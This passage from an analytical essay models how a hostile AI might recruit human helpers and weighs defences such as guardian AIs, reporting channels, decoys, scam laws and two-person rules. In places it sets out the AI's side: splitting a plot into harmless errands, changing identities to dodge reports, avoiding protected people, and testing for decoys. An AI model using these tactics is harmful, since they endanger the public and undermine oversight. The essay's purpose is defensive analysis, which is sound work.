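approaches. If half the population has a guardian and *r* is only 1%, that is 200 approaches.

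For the open role, one person in 10,000 would agree. If guardians stop nine attempts in ten, each approach wins a helper with probability *s* × (1 − *c* × *e*), which is 0.0055%. The AI can expect to have won about 0.01 helpers by the first report. It would need about 18,000 approaches to expect one helper, and these would produce about 90 reports.

| Example (*e* = 0.9 throughout) | *c* | *r* | *s* | Approaches by the first report | Expected helpers by then |
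|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open role | 50% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.01 |
| Coverage as low as Lojack's | 2% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Guardians rarely report | 50% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 1.1 |
| An errand that more people accept | 50% | 1% | 1 in 100 | 200 | 1.1 |
| The same errand, rarely reported | 50% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 110 |

Reporting could therefore achieve much more than blocking at low coverage. With guardians for 2% of the population, blocking would leave 4,910 of the 5,000 willing people available, but a guardian would probably report the AI before it reached any of them. Reporting is weakest in the case shown in the last row, because if the job is to photograph a doorway for forty dollars, many people will say yes and a guardian will see little to report.

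For a scarce role, the value of reports depends heavily on *r*. Suppose 200 people have access to a laboratory store, 1% of them would help the AI, and half have guardians. If *r* is 1%, the AI has a 46% chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it. If the laboratory had those guardians report any unusual question about the store, and this raised *r* to 50%, the chance would fall to about 2%.

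All this assumes that the AI can't recognise guardian owners. If it can avoid all of them, as in the worst cases of displacement, the reports stop. But in the open role, an AI that avoided nine owners in ten would still draw its first report after about 1,100 approaches, and could expect to have recruited only 0.1 helpers by then. To expect one helper before the first report, it would have to avoid about 99% of owners. Clues such as age or type of phone are probably not accurate enough for that.

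### What has to happen after a report

A report of a recruitment attempt helps only if someone receives it, connects it with other attempts, and acts before the recruiter changes its identity. Lojack made this simple because its signal led the police to the car and sometimes to the thief. Even so, the company had to reach an agreement with the police in each new market. Gonzalez-Navarro explains that in Mexico the company helped run the tracking because it did not trust the local police to do so alone, though only the police could legally take back a stolen car.

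A report about a hostile AI might identify only an account, which the AI could abandon within minutes. The AI could also vary its name and wording for each person, so that two reports of the same campaign looked unrelated. Investigators would do better to compare details that are harder to change, such as the account that pays the helpers, the delivery address or the intended target. A report that identifies the target may be the most useful, because a laboratory that knows about the plot can change its locks without knowing who the courier is.

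A quick response to reports matters in proportion to how fast the AI contacts people. If the AI contacted 300 people a day and the authorities took a week to respond to the first report, it would make another 2,100 approaches and could gain an average of 0.12 more helpers. If it contacted all 50 million adults in one afternoon, it could have about 2,750 helpers before anyone had read the reports.

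### Ukraine's recruitment chatbot

Ukraine runs a reporting scheme for almost exactly this problem. Its security service, the SBU, set up a chatbot on Telegram because Russian recruiters most often use that app to find people for arson, sabotage and bomb attacks. According to the SBU's *‘Burn the FSB-man’*, a person can report an offer in a few clicks by entering which app the recruiter used, the proposed target, and the recruiter's phone number or nickname.

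The chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). By February 2026 it had received over 18,000, according to SBU adviser Olena Semykina in LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). That is about 1,300 a month between the two dates. People will evidently report recruiters in large numbers if reporting is easy.

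It is much harder to tell what the reports achieved. The SBU's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* (2026) counts more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026, of which the authorities solved 249, and says that they prevented 84. It doesn't say how many of these successes began with a report from the public. Euromaidan Press credits the chatbot with helping to detain more than 600 people over 18 months, but the chatbot did not exist for most of that time. Nobody knows how many people received offers and did not report them either, so we can't get a value for *r* from these figures.

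Semykina gives one case in which a report worked. Officers had visited a school or college in the Ternopil region to warn students about recruitment. A few days later, a student told a juvenile police officer that someone had tried to recruit her. Her report prevented a crime and led the authorities to identify the handler. She went to a person rather than the chatbot. The officers who give these talks also hand out their own phone numbers, so personal contact may have mattered more than the software.

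Recruiters have also found a way to discourage reports. The SBU's *SSU warns* (2026) describes Russian operatives who pose as officers of the SBU or the police. Semykina says they find older people through a pharmacy database, tell them that a soldier is working for the enemy, and ask them to follow him or put a package under his car. Someone who thinks the SBU gave him the job sees no reason to report it to the SBU. When officers arrested one military pensioner, he still believed he had been working for his own country.

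A guardian could report such a call even if its owner believed the story, and could do so through a fixed channel that the caller could not impersonate. If the recruiter used the same story on people with guardians, their reports could lead the police to the recruiter before the pensioner planted anything, even if he had no guardian himself.

### False reports and private messages

Automatic reports could easily overwhelm the people who read them. Suppose 25 million guardians each check 50 messages and calls a day and wrongly report one in a million. They would send 1,250 false reports a day, nearly as many reports as Ukraine's chatbot receives in a month. A hostile AI that contacted 300 people a day would add one or two genuine reports. Investigators could find them only by looking for reports that resembled each other, but an ordinary marketing campaign would also produce many similar reports.

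An attacker could buy guardians of its own and have them report invented approaches, which would hide the real ones or get an innocent person's account closed. Guardian makers could make this harder by requiring several independent owners to report the same thing before they acted, but the delay would give the recruiter more time.

False reports also harm the people in the conversation. At 1,250 a day, guardians would wrongly pass on about 456,000 exchanges a year. In one, a woman might be asking her brother to take medicine to their mother, and neither of them agreed to let a stranger read it. Guardians could reduce the harm by sending only a few details, much as the Ukrainian form does, and leaving out the owner's reply. If the reply were included, owners who had been tempted might be reporting themselves for a crime.

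Guardians could ask permission before each report, but embarrassed or frightened owners would often refuse. If guardians reported without asking, some people would refuse to have one at all. Because the time to the first report depends on *c* × *r*, a rule that doubled *r* but drove away half the owners would not increase the number of reports, and the owners who left would lose their protection. Forethought and Branwen both design the guardian to serve its user, which does not fit easily with secret reports. Many owners might accept automatic reports about strangers if messages from friends and family stayed private, though recruiters who first became friends would then go unreported.

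### Decoys

A decoy chatbot poses as a gullible person and keeps a scammer talking. This can do some good against human scammers even if nobody arrests them, because it takes up time they could have spent on a real victim. An AI that could hold a conversation for two cents would lose very little by talking to a decoy.

Decoys would be more useful for gathering evidence. A decoy that accepted the job might learn the address, the payment method and the target, and it could report every approach it received. It could also pretend to have no guardian. An AI that avoided protected people to escape being reported would then be more likely to approach decoys, which would still report it.

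In the open role with half the adults covered, the 25 million people without guardians include about 2,500 who would agree to help. If defenders ran 125,000 decoy accounts that looked like such people, about one approach in 200 would reach a decoy, the same rate of reports as guardians produce when *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 1%. Decoys would also make up 98% of the accounts that accepted the job. Even 2,500 decoys would make half of the acceptances false.

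A recruiter could test for decoys by assigning a small physical task that a chatbot cannot do, such as photographing a station. Russian recruiters in Europe already begin with simple jobs. Police officers could do some of these jobs for a decoy, but hardly for thousands of accounts. Decoys would therefore be most convincing for online work, which a hostile AI could often do itself.

### Why herd immunity mostly doesn't apply

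Vaccination protects unvaccinated people by breaking chains of infection. Let *R* be the number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune, each case infects only *R* × (1 − *v*) others. Outbreaks die out when this is below one, which happens when

v > 1 − 1/R

Half the population has to be immune if *R* is 2, and 95% if *R* is 20. When *R* is below one, each outbreak ends before it reaches most of the people who are not immune.

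Like the vaccination target for measles, this threshold doesn't apply to a hostile AI that contacts each person directly, because there is no person-to-person spread for protected people to block.

It may apply when helpers recruit other helpers. The SBU's report on its work in 2025, *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026), describes an alleged case in Zaporizhzhia in which a priest looked for pro-Russian listeners during his sermons and recruited a mobilised 41-year-old man, who passed on information about army units. In Mykolaiv, Russian services allegedly recruited a woman, who then got information about a defence plant from her partner, an employee there. The second case shows how an attacker could reach someone in a scarce role through someone with no special access. The worker's guardian might see no reason to be suspicious of his partner's questions.

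For recruitment, *R* is the number of further helpers each helper would bring in if nobody had a guardian, and *c* × *e* replaces *v*. With an *R* of 1.5, recruitment would grow until it ran short of willing people, unless *c* × *e* exceeded one third. If half the population had guardians that stopped nine in ten attempts, *c* × *e* would be 0.45 and each helper would bring in only 0.825 others, so recruitment would stop growing. If those guardians stopped only a quarter of requests from friends, *c* × *e* would be 0.125 and recruitment would keep growing.

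The Ukrainian figures suggest that *R* may already be below one. In 2025 the SBU exposed 36 Russian agent networks with 152 members. Even if other members recruited everyone except the first person in each network, the 152 members would have recruited 116 people, or 0.76 each. Arrests cut some of these networks short, so the number might have been higher without them. But spies also have good reason not to tell many friends what they are doing.

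When *R* is below one, guardians can still shorten the chains. For each direct recruit, the AI gains an average of 1/(1 − *R*) helpers, including that recruit. With an *R* of 0.76 the average is about 4.2, and a *c* × *e* of 0.45 would reduce it to about 1.7. This would do little against a plot that needs three couriers, since the AI could recruit all three itself. It would matter much more to the AI in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, which needs a mass movement and would probably rely on followers to spread its message.

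### Relatives as a bridge

Someone without a guardian may still benefit from a relative's. If a woman without a guardian sends all her calls through her daughter, who has one, a stranger trying to recruit the mother must first get past both the daughter and the guardian. The guardian could also report the attempt.

Such arrangements would not change the totals much unless they were common. If half of all adults had a guardian and a tenth of the others had a relative who screened everything for them, effective coverage would rise from 50% to 55%. In the open role, the number of willing helpers would fall from 2,750 to 2,525.

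Screening also keeps out people with a good reason to call. In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen was calling his great-aunt only to ask whether he could use her driveway during a long trip. A scam caller would have tried the next number. Many older people would not accept being out of reach of their own family, and they may not want a daughter to hear every call from the doctor.

A relative who only gives advice is less intrusive, but the person has to ask for it. Relatives and friends can also be the recruiters, as they are for many money mules. A relative who screens the person's calls can keep strangers out, but nobody else checks what the relative asks for.

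Isolated people have no relative to do any of this. Strangers' guardian AIs could still protect them by reporting the recruiter, but only if the recruiter had already contacted some of those strangers. A recruiter who looked for lonely people might spend months on a few of them without ever writing to anyone whose guardian would report it.

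## How could the gap be closed?

Defenders could give everyone a guardian AI, restrict people who refuse to believe a warning, police the channels that recruiters use, or protect people with critical access first. If only a few people could fill a role, protecting them would take few resources and help a great deal. Nothing closes the gap completely for roles that many people could fill, but controls on channels could make incomplete coverage much more useful by limiting how many people a hostile AI can approach.

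### A guardian on every phone

If every phone came with a free guardian already switched on, most people who would never look for one would have one anyway, including those who can't afford one, have no interest in AI or have nobody to install it for them. People with old phones would still go without, as would anyone who switched the guardian off.

The Lojack car tracker gives a rough measure of how much a default can matter. In American cities, where owners had to buy it, about 2% of cars had it after five years. In Mexico, 60% of the owners who got it free with a new Ford later paid to keep it. The countries and the cars differed, so the default explains only part of the difference. Phone makers could test the effect more directly by turning scam warnings on in some new phones and off in others, then counting how many owners had them on a year later.

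India tried to make a security app universal in 2025. A directive dated 28 November gave phone makers and importers 90 days to put the government's Sanchar Saathi app on new phones. The Press Information Bureau (2025) said companies should also try to use software updates to add it to phones already on their way to buyers. The app lets people check whether a handset is genuine, block a stolen phone and report fraudulent calls.

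The government withdrew the order on 3 December. Bloomberg Government's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025) attributes the reversal to public and opposition fears about privacy and surveillance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* adds that large technology companies also resisted, and that the government had issued the order confidentially. Nagpal's *Govt backtracks on Sanchar Saathi app mandatory pre-installation decision following uproar* (2025) reports that the communications minister replied that the app could not spy on anyone and did nothing until the user registered.

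Critics had some reason to doubt that using the app would be voluntary. The directive told manufacturers to ensure that the app's functions were not disabled or restricted, while the Ministry of Communications' *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) said that users could remove it at any time. The instruction may have applied only to manufacturers, but keeping the order confidential made that less clear.

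By then 14 million people had downloaded the app, about 1% of India's population. Installing it by default could have raised that share greatly, but the order never took effect, so nobody knows how many owners would have kept the app. People would also have to accept much more from a guardian, which reads their private messages, so a government that required one would face a stronger surveillance objection. It could not answer that objection by promising what the software does today, because a later update could make it do more.

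It would be better for the guardian to analyse messages on the phone and send nothing elsewhere without permission, and for outside experts to inspect its code. Owners could also choose among several suppliers, such as a bank or a charity, or remove the guardian. A range of suppliers would make it less likely that one recruitment script gets past every guardian. However, a guardian that sent nothing elsewhere could not report recruiters, so people without guardians would lose some indirect protection.

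The cost depends on how good the guardian has to be. At Branwen's target price of $1,000 a month, guardians for 50 million adults would cost $600 billion a year. If the price fell to $12 a month, as it might after four years of rapid progress, they would cost $7.2 billion a year. Covering only the fifth of adults who might otherwise go without would then cost about $1.4 billion.

Even if everyone kept the guardian on, a guardian that failed one time in ten would still leave a hostile AI plenty of helpers for an open role. Someone who wanted to help the AI could also avoid the guardian by buying a second phone.

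### Restricting people who will not listen

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets the police protect people who trust a scammer more than a warning, even against their wishes. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) explains that an officer can issue a restriction order if the officer reasonably believes someone will send money to a scammer, or withdraw cash or borrow money for one. The order goes to the seven main retail banks by default. It stops transfers out of the person's accounts, withdrawals from cash machines and all use of credit.

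The law has several safeguards. The police may use an order only after other attempts to convince the person have failed. The person can ask the police for access to money for bills and daily expenses. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a total of about six months. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

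The police have used this power rarely. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), they had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, seven and a half months after the law took effect. Nine were still in force, two had reached the maximum length, and the police had lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer at risk. Singapore has about 90 reported scam cases a day, so the police issued fewer than one order per thousand cases. Milder steps are much more common. The Singapore Police Force's *Infographic for ASCB 2025* records more than 32,800 text alerts to over 26,000 victims.

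In *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, Lim (2025), an opposition member of parliament, called the orders potentially very intrusive. Lim wanted people to be able to opt out in advance or choose trusted relatives to administer the restrictions instead. An advance choice would respect what people wanted before a scammer got to them, and a waiting period could stop a scammer from talking them into opting out at the last moment. Choosing a relative is riskier, because relatives sometimes steal from each other. Singapore's banks also offer a voluntary tool called Money Lock. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025) describes it as a way to set aside savings that nobody can then transfer digitally.

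Another criticism is that the restrictions are too blunt. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten requests. Another member of parliament asked about spending limits that would make such requests unnecessary. The ministry replied that banks would have to change their systems significantly, and that it had decided not to prioritize this.

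A restriction order would do little against recruitment, because it stops money from leaving an account and a courier need not send any. To stop the courier, the police would have to keep him away from the parcel. In principle, this could be easier to justify than restricting people to protect their own savings, because most people accept that the state may interfere with someone to prevent harm to others. But it would be hard to prove that the parcel was part of a plot before anyone had delivered it.

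Singapore is also considering restrictions on helpers. Goh (2026) presented the government's plan in September in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*. The police could order banks, phone companies and other services to limit what they provide to a suspected scam helper for up to three years. Goh said that first-time money mules would generally face one year of restrictions, during which they could still use a bank counter and receive their salaries. He gave the example of a woman who was warned for letting scammers use her bank account and then let them use her accounts at two other banks.

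Members of parliament worried about mistakes and wanted an appeal channel outside the police. *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (He, 2026) asked the government to publish the number of orders, appeals and errors each year. Goh promised to consider publishing more figures, and noted that only six people had asked the police to reconsider any of the more than 70,000 website-blocking directions they issued in 2026. So few requests are weak evidence of accuracy, since real scammers have little reason to appeal and innocent owners may not know how.

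These restrictions would mostly affect people already known to the police. That could help against fraud, which needs a steady supply of money mules, but a plot that needs only three couriers could use people with clean records.

### Policing the channels

Controls on job sites, payments and phone lines can protect people whether or not they have a guardian. They also make guardians more useful by limiting how many people a hostile AI can approach. Guardians reduce the AI's chance of filling an open role far more when it can approach only a few thousand people than when it can approach everyone. That benefit would disappear if the AI could tell which people had guardians and avoid those people.

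The RentAHuman study, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, tested whether simple rules could pick out abusive job adverts. Its researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar, wrote seven rules and ran them on all 303 postings. The rules flagged 52, of which the researchers had classed 51 as abusive and one as harmless. One rule flagged 35 postings that offered many places at low pay. Another flagged 18 that moved contact or payment to apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The other five covered bulk account creation, shared passwords, login codes, secrecy or impersonation, and paid follows on social media.

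This result probably overstates how well the rules work. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the adverts, then tested them on the same adverts. They argue that this order kept the rules from influencing the labels, but it allowed the labels to influence the rules. It is easy to write rules that find the bad adverts when you already know which ones they are. The labels weren't quite independent of the rules either, because the researchers decided that two borderline adverts were abusive after the rules had flagged them. If they had decided the other way, there would have been three false alarms. A fair test would run the same rules on adverts from a later month.

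The rules are also better suited to fraud than to a threshold harm. The rule that flags postings with many places at low pay caught 34 of the 51 abusive postings, but a hostile AI looking for one courier would not trigger it. The researchers acknowledge that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording an advert, keeping the conversation on the site or splitting a large job into small ones.

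Even a much better filter would miss a plan split into harmless-looking tasks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical AI that plans a terrorist attack and gives different people five legal errands: buying fertiliser, buying a backpack, renting storage space, finding out where a sports event will take place, and buying tickets to it. A website could look for suspicious combinations, but they would be hard to find if the AI used several accounts on several sites.

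Mehta and Deshkumar also suggest limiting how fast each account can post, requiring a person to approve risky jobs, and telling workers whether an advert came through software. These measures would slow a recruiter and give a guardian better information. They propose adding controls to the software that connects AI agents to such sites, so that an agent would need its owner's approval to post certain jobs. This could restrain a coding assistant that outsources work without asking, but a hostile AI that ran its own software could leave the controls out.

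Payments are another place to intervene. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that banks can identify customers, stop transfers and freeze accounts, while nobody can normally halt or reverse a cryptocurrency transaction. Authorities still have some control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and the issuers of some digital coins can freeze them. But users can turn to exchanges with lax identity checks or services that hide where the money came from.

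Marino and Juels also worry about smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically when certain conditions are met. A helper who distrusts an anonymous employer might accept a job if the contract guaranteed payment, and the offer could stay open even after someone shut down the AI that made it. But the contract needs a reliable way to check that the work is done, which is easy for a digital transfer and much harder for a parcel left behind a door. Their argument is hypothetical, and they do not measure how many people would accept such offers. On RentAHuman, only 13 of the 303 postings listed pay in cryptocurrency, so controls on ordinary payments could still matter a good deal.

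Singapore again gives the most detailed example for telephone networks. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), phone companies have capped monthly-contract SIM cards at ten per person since February. Major banks' apps now show a notification when the bank really is calling. In the first half of 2026 the police disrupted 47,500 mobile lines and 37,500 WhatsApp lines linked to scams. Reported scam cases fell by 14.4% from a year earlier, and losses fell by 17.9%.

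So many measures were in force that nobody can tell which ones worked. Some scams may also have moved elsewhere. Cases on Carousell, an online marketplace, rose by 17.1% while cases on the other major platforms under the same rules fell. The police also saw scammers still collecting cash and valuables from victims in person. The restriction orders at first covered only banks, although Sun accepted that scammers could also use cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance firms and e-wallets.

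Suppliers of dangerous materials have an advantage over the other channels because they only have to check that the buyer has a legitimate use for the material. They don't need to know who recruited the buyer. Many countries already require such checks for some ingredients of explosives. A careful supplier could stop Yudkowsky's single-helper plan even if the helper never suspected anything. But in the five errands example, only the seller of the fertiliser would have an obvious reason to ask questions. Strict checks would also make people with legitimate access to the material more attractive to recruit.

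### Who is liable when an AI does the hiring?

A filter can't catch every harmless-looking errand, so some legal scholars want to give the people involved more reason to be careful. In English law, an innocent agent is someone who commits a criminal act for another person without knowing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* illustrates this with an old case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife.

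If an AI takes Saunders's place, there may be nobody to convict. The law does not treat the AI as a person or as capable of criminal intent. The AI's user may have asked only for a way to make money, and its developer may not have foreseen the crime. The worker is guilty only if he knew the essential facts, although deliberately avoiding them may count as knowledge.

The paper considers five scenarios, each involving a user, an AI, a developer and a worker. It finds a party not liable in nine of the 20 outcomes. That figure overstates the gap, because five of the nine concern the AI. The gap is clearest when an AI turns a lawful instruction into a crime and hires unsuspecting people, since every human involved may then be innocent.

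The paper proposes making users and workers liable for risks that are common knowledge, even without proof of intent or carelessness. It would also make knowingly bypassing an AI's safety guardrails a crime and hold developers strictly liable for harm to society as a whole. It rejects punishing the AI, since a user could just open a new chat. It compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who may have to pay for the damage if it escapes.

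But a hostile AI may have no keeper the police can find. The paper notes that the worker could then be the only identifiable person, giving the authorities a strong incentive to blame him. That would seem unfair if he had carried a parcel in good faith, and punishing him would not deter the AI.

Singapore's bill shows how the law could require more care from helpers. It covers people who supply someone else with an account on a major online service. The law would presume they knew the account was for an unlawful purpose if they gained anything from the deal, or if they failed to take reasonable steps to find out who wanted the account and why. They could avoid conviction by showing that they had reasonable grounds to believe the purpose was lawful. One member of parliament suggested exempting very small gains, but Goh replied that scammers' helpers would then keep their fees just below the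 limit.

If the same presumption applied to errands, someone who earned forty dollars for photographing a doorway might have to explain why the job had seemed legitimate. That could make workers ask useful questions, but it could also make ordinary casual work risky. It wouldn't deter people who don't know the law, like the former money mules in the British interviews. A courier who became suspicious halfway through might also stay silent for fear of arrest. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by protecting people who report a job before it does any harm.

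### Critical staff first

When few people hold a role that an attacker needs, defenders can protect nearly all of them. In the earlier example, 200 people had access to a laboratory store and 1% of them would help an attacker. At $1,000 a month each, guardians for all 200 would cost only $2.4 million a year. If those guardians stopped nine in ten recruitment attempts, the attacker's chance of finding a helper would fall from 86% to 18%.

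The laboratory could go further by requiring two people to open the store. The attacker would then need two helpers, and its chance of finding them would be about 2%, assuming it had to win over each one separately. The rule protects against blackmail and sincere belief as well as deception, and it works even if an employee ignores the guardian. But it takes more staff time, and it fails if one keyholder can trick another into opening the door.

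The 200 people should include any cleaners, guards and contractors who can get to the store, and their guardians should cover personal phones as well as work accounts. Few employees would want their employer to read messages from their family, so an independent supplier could run the guardians and tell the employer only about attempts to get at the store. Staff might still feel they had no real choice, so the employer should limit the requirement to jobs where one person's mistake could cause great harm.

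A government or an industry body would have to cover every laboratory that keeps a given material, not only those willing to pay, because an attacker could turn to one that wasn't covered.

None of this helps with open roles. If one adult in 10,000 would forward a parcel, the attacker could expect 5,000 helpers overall but only 0.02 among the 200 laboratory workers. Giving all those workers perfect guardians would leave the supply of couriers practically unchanged.

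### Making people harder to recruit

Defenders could also try to reduce susceptibility (*s*), the share of people who would agree to help if they had no guardian. This would protect people who refuse every kind of software, and a recruiter could not easily tell whom to avoid. In the earlier example with 10,000 random approaches and guardians that stop 81% of recruitment, halving *s* would cut the chance of finding a helper from 17% to about 9%. It would make no practical difference against an AI that could approach everyone, because 475 people would still agree, down from 950.

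Income support is an obvious candidate because many known recruits were short of money. In the British survey of people who had moved money for others or were willing to, those who had done it were more likely to be under severe financial stress, but that doesn't show that extra income would have stopped them. Someone with a decent income might still take forty dollars for an easy errand, especially if it looked harmless. Researchers could learn more by checking whether recruitment falls among refugees when they become eligible for benefits or are allowed to work. Income support would be an expensive way to stop a few couriers, but governments have many other reasons to provide it.

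Human contact has slightly more direct evidence behind it. Former money mules said that advice from a friend or relative was a crucial step in getting out, and a Ukrainian student reported a recruiter a few days after officers had visited her school or college. Singapore's police estimate that interventions with victims prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026, though these were people about to lose money rather than help a plot.

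Persuasion can also take a long time. Singapore's police may extend a restriction order to collect evidence to show the person or to bring in the family, yet only one of the first 12 orders had ended because the person seemed safe. The orders applied to people nobody had managed to convince earlier, so visits might work much better before a recruiter has won someone's trust. Regular visits could also help isolated people whom no guardian reaches, but they would probably soon stop welcoming a visitor who came only to check for suspicious friends.

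### Which measures suit which route?

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Main cost | What it leaves open | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians on every phone | Most phone owners | Computing, loss of privacy | People who refuse or ignore them | Deception |
| Restrictions without consent | People the police already suspect or worry about | Loss of autonomy, police time | First-time couriers | Fraud victims, repeat money mules |
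| Channel controls | Anyone the recruiter contacts through that channel | Delays and errors for honest users | Harmless-looking errands, uncontrolled channels | Payment, deception at scale |
| Guardians and two-person rules for critical staff | People with rare access | Staff time, privacy at work | All open roles | All four routes into scarce roles |
| Income support and human contact | People short of money or company | Public spending, time | Committed or merely careless helpers | Payment, attachment |

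Guardians are best suited to countering recruitment by deception, because they can check facts before their owners act. If a fake employer offers a job that seems lawful, the guardian can look into the company while the job site checks who placed the advert. The two checks are independent, so a recruiter would have to get past both.

Payment for a harmless-looking errand is harder to stop, since both checks may find nothing wrong. Controls on the plan's final steps, such as a supplier's questions or a second key to the laboratory, are more promising because they don't require anyone to recognise the earlier errands as part of a plot.

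When someone helps a hostile AI because they are attached to it, a visit from a person they already trust may work better than another warning on the phone. Someone who helps because they believe in the AI's cause may have discussed it with friends and still want to help. Defenders can do little about that unless the help requires access that few people have, in which case a two-person rule for that access would mean the AI needed a second convert.

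People under coercion need a way to get help without making their situation worse. An employer could promise that staff who report blackmail will not lose their jobs over what the blackmailer reveals. The police could offer similar protection to someone who has already done one small favour and is now being threatened into doing a larger one. A guardian could tell its owner that this help exists, but only the employer or the police could promise leniency.
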